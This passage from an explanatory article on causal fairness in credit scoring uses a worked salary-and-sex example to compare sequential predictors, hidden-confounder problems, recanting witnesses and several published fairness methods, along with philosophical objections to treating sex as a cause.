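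The predictions are very different, though, because experience is now downstream of salary and the lender has to regenerate it. Everyone's fitted salary is 45. If the lender still allows the direct effect of sex on experience, every woman's score is 40.75 and every man's is 40.25. The four-point advantage for men has become a half-point advantage for women, and the score now depends only on sex.

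Dates can often settle the direction of an arrow. For example, a salary paid this year can't affect experience gained ten years ago. But salary and experience build up together over a career, so a diagram with a single arrow between them simplifies a process that may run both ways.

### A hidden cause of salary and repayment

Some variables may be missing from the diagram altogether. Suppose that ability, H, raises both salary and repayment, and the lender has no record of it. Let H have a mean of zero and be unrelated to sex and experience:

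W = 30 + 2Z − 6A + H + noise

Y = 10 + 0.5W + Z − 2A + H + noise

The variance of H is 8, and so is that of the remaining noise in salary. As before, a person's deviation from the typical salary for their sex and experience, U, has a variance of 16, but half of it now comes from ability. On average, then, H is half of U. When the lender regresses Y on salary, experience and sex, the regression can't include H, so it adds the best available guess:

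0.5U = 0.5(W − 30 − 2Z + 6A) = −15 + 0.5W − Z + 3A

Adding this to the true equation for Y gives the fitted outcome model:

−5 + W + A

None of the coefficients matches the true causal effect. The estimated effect of salary is twice the true one, and the estimated direct effect of experience is zero when it should not be. Women appear to score 1 point higher than men with the same salary and experience, but the true direct effect of being a woman is to lower the score by 2 points. The sign changes because a woman who earns as much as an equally experienced man does so despite the pay gap, so she is probably more able than he is.

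The sequential prediction is still correct. Averaging out sex turns the outcome model into −4.5 + W, and entering the fitted salary gives

Ŷ = −4.5 + (27 + 2Z) = 22.5 + 2Z

which is the original formula. The errors cancel because the regression's guess about ability is proportional to U. The fitted salary is 3 above what women with the same experience typically earn and 3 below what men typically earn, so the guess averages zero over the two sexes. A single regression of repayment on sex and experience gives the same answer, since it never needed to know how much of the effect comes through salary.

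A corrected salary also works here. The woman with 12 years of experience who earns 52 would score 50.5 instead of 48.5. The 2 extra points are appropriate because her above-average salary suggests above-average ability.

### Where this protection fails

Now suppose the lender considers the salary path acceptable and wants to remove only the direct effect of sex. It would score applicants with −4.5 + W, using observed salaries. A typical man would then score 6 points more than a typical woman with the same experience. Removing the direct effect should have reduced the unconstrained gap from 5 points to 3, but the lender's attempt has increased women's disadvantage instead.

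The error also matters if the lender updates its two equations separately. In the earlier case where employers raise the reward for a year of experience to $2,500, the lender would raise the value of a year to 2.5 points instead of 2.25, because the fitted outcome model overstates the effect of salary.

Interactions can break the protection even if the lender uses fitted salaries and never updates them. Suppose employers reward ability in men but ignore it in women, whose salaries vary just as much for other reasons. The outcome model is −5 + W for men and 8 + 0.5W + Z for women. The average of the two is 1.5 + 0.75W + 0.5Z, and the sequential prediction becomes 21.75 + 2Z. Everyone's score is 0.75 points too low, because the error in the men's equation no longer has a matching error in the women's. If the pay gap also grows with experience, as in the earlier example where women got smaller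 rises, the prediction increases by 1.775 points per year of experience instead of 1.85, so an applicant with 12 years of experience loses 0.9 points.

### When the data can't separate the paths

In the example with ability, the lender can estimate the total effect of sex among people with equal experience, which is −5 points. It can't estimate how much of this is direct. If k is the part of the apparent salary effect that is really due to ability, the two effects are

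direct effect = 1 − 6k

effect through salary = −6 + 6k

They add up to −5 for every k, and the data fit every value of k equally well. In the example k is 0.5, but if it were below one sixth, the direct effect would favour women. Statisticians call such an effect *not identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

An effect can also be unidentified even when the lender has recorded every common cause. Suppose the lender disallows the path from sex through salary and savings to repayment, but allows the path from salary straight to repayment. To define the disallowed effect for a woman, we have to imagine her savings based on the salary she would earn as a man, but her repayment based on the salary she earns as a woman. The effect can depend on how these two salaries are related, and nobody ever observes both for the same person.

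A variable in this position is called a *recanting witness*. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) uses an earlier theorem that, without hidden common causes, a path-specific effect can be estimated from observational data if and only if the diagram contains no recanting witness for it. The theorem assumes nothing about the form of the equations. In a linear model, one can calculate the effect even with a recanting witness, because a person's two salaries always differ by the same $6,000.

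Zhang and colleagues reason that a data owner may want to prevent discrimination even when it can't be measured. If they find a recanting witness, they delete arrows into the outcome until no disallowed path runs through that variable. They then change the outcome's probabilities as little as possible to bring the remaining discriminatory effects below a threshold, and generate new data from the altered model.

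Nabi and Shpitser object that this "amounts to 'redefining success.'" If the original diagram represents what one believes about the world, they argue, calculations in an altered diagram tell us nothing about whether real decisions are fair. They would rather have no method today than a correction that leaves discrimination in place, and they suggest three alternatives:

- Measure the hidden cause, or find a reliable stand-in for it.
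- Estimate a wider effect that includes the disallowed path, such as the −5 points above. This limits the disallowed effect only if all the included effects have the same sign.
- Calculate bounds on the effect.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Nabi and Shpitser are right that an altered diagram can't measure existing discrimination, because the lender can't remove the real causal link between salary and repayment. But the lender does control its own formula, and if the formula ignores savings, nothing can influence the score through savings, whatever the true diagram is. Deleting arrows is therefore a defensible way to design a predictor, as long as the lender accepts the loss of information and checks that other inputs don't become proxies.

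Nabi and Shpitser also complain that Zhang and colleagues repair the training data but leave new applicants' data as they are, and so can't guarantee fair predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Adult data, where the effect of sex through marital status was 17.5 percentage points. They trained on repaired data and predicted for people whose data they had not altered. The effect in the predictions was about 4 points, below their threshold of 5, and accuracy was about 80.5%. An earlier repair method reduced the effect to 5 points in the training data, but the effect in its predictions was nearly 17. The complaint is therefore justified against some methods, but Zhang and colleagues' method did well in this test.

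### Allowing for hidden causes

Rho and colleagues calculate bounds on each effect without assuming that the equations are linear or that there are no hidden causes. Their method searches for diagrams compatible with the data and discards those that conflict with background knowledge. It then samples many versions of the hidden variables and equations that could have produced the data, which gives a range of values for each effect. In simulations with 50,000 observations, the ranges contained the true values.

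For COMPAS, only the range for race was narrow. The estimated direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score was between −23.5 and 0.1 points. The effect of sex through the mediators ranged from −6 to 17 points, so even its direction is unknown. Ranges this wide accurately reflect the uncertainty, but a lender can't build a predictor from them. Rho and colleagues had already reduced every variable to two categories, and finer data would have made the calculation even harder.

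Schröder and colleagues use *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change a conclusion. The user sets a limit on the strength of hidden causes, where 1 means there are none, and the method returns upper and lower bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects. It can also train a predictor to keep the worst case within those bounds small. The method allows for hidden causes that the protected attribute shares with the outcome, the mediator or the permitted inputs, but not for those shared by the mediator and the outcome, such as ability in the salary example.

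The lender can do its own rough sensitivity analysis with the formulas above. To conclude that sex has a direct effect against women, it only has to believe that ability accounts for more than one sixth of the point that each extra $1,000 of salary seems to add (k > 1/6).

### Working with an uncertain diagram

Other methods assume no hidden causes but allow for doubt about which way the arrows point. Causal discovery algorithms can often find which variables are directly connected but not the direction of every arrow. They may link salary and experience, for example, without showing which causes the other. In *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) list every set of variables that could be the direct causes of the protected attribute. They estimate the attribute's effect on the prediction for each set, and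 train the predictor to reduce the largest of these effects.

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) applies the same worst-case idea to groups of variables. A diagram of a few groups requires far fewer statistical tests than one of many separate variables, so there is less room for error. If the groups don't give enough information to measure the effect, the method splits some of them up. The table shows some of the results, where unfairness is the distance between the distributions of predictions when the protected attributes are set to different values.

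| Method | Adult, AUC | Adult, unfairness | German Credit, AUC | German Credit, unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables, no constraint | 0.874 | 0.030 | 0.762 | 0.173 |
| Protected attributes left out | 0.805 | 0.018 | 0.695 | 0.101 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.764 | 0.015 | 0.750 | 0.151 |
| Chikahara | 0.829 | 0.014 | 0.760 | 0.065 |

On German Credit, Chikahara's method removed more than half of the unfairness with almost no loss of AUC. On Adult, it was about as fair as the method of Li and colleagues but more accurate. But nobody knows the true diagram for either dataset, so Chikahara measured unfairness using diagrams from earlier papers, and the unfairness figures are wrong if those diagrams are wrong.

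Neither method does quite what the lender wants, because both limit the total effect of the protected attribute, apart from what passes through variables the user has declared admissible, and neither generates a fitted mediator. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, by Valério and colleagues (2026), presents a method for measuring bias rather than removing it. The method repeats causal discovery on many resampled versions of the data and reports how much the fairness measures vary across the resulting diagrams. A lender could similarly build a sequential predictor for each plausible diagram and compare the scores. In the salary example, the scores for the woman with 12 years of experience would range from 40.5 to 48.5, and the lender would at least know which assumptions her score depends on.

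### Whether sex and race can be causes

All of these methods assume that sex or race could have been different while the rest of the model stayed the same. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption. They argue that one cannot intervene on sex, and that what a diagram shows as its effects are partly what make it a social category. If being underpaid is part of what it means to be a woman in a certain labour market, there is no separate attribute whose effect on salary the lender could remove.

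Rahmattalabi replies by replacing the attribute with other people's perception of it. Nobody can change an applicant's race, but researchers have changed the names on otherwise identical CVs and counted the responses. Such an experiment measures only the discrimination a name triggers, so changing the applicant's zip code might give a different result. Nabi and Shpitser cite a similar test from a 1996 appeal court ruling, which held that the central issue in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same.

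This reply works well for the direct effect in the salary example, since one could hide applicants' names from the loan officers who compile the repayment scores. It works less well for the pay gap, which reflects the perceptions of many employers over many years. It doesn't cover differences caused by something other than how people perceive the applicant, such as upbringing.

The lender could instead drop the causal language and say only that equally experienced men and women differ by $6,000 in pay, and that it has chosen not to let this difference affect its scores. The formula would be the same. But the lender would still have to explain why it removes this difference and keeps the difference in experience, which is hard to do without mentioning causes.

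### Whether path-based rules can leave everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and co-authors argued in 2022 that path-based fairness rules can leave every group worse off. The salary example shows how this could happen. Suppose the lender approves the best half of the men and the best half of the women, and that experience and the noise terms are normally distributed. If the lender ranks applicants by their sequential predictions, the approved men have an average repayment score of 48.2 and the approved women 39.2. If it also uses actual salaries to rank people within each sex, the averages rise to 48.6 and 39.6. Each sex gets the same number of loans either way, but under the sequential predictions more of the loans go to people who will struggle to repay, and the lender refuses better candidates of both sexes.

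The effect is larger when discrimination has tainted the permitted inputs. A lender that replaces both salary and experience with fitted values gives everyone a score of 40.5, so it has to approve everyone, refuse everyone or choose applicants at random.

In this example, the loss comes from discarding each person's own deviation, not from closing the disallowed path. The corrected salary avoids the loss because it leaves the ranking within each sex unchanged. A correction that also changed that ranking could again favour worse payers. The lender would also need to know each applicant's sex to correct salaries and apply separate cut-offs. Where the law forbids using sex in this way, the lender has to weigh the 0.4 points that each group loses against the 3 points that women would otherwise lose to the pay gap.
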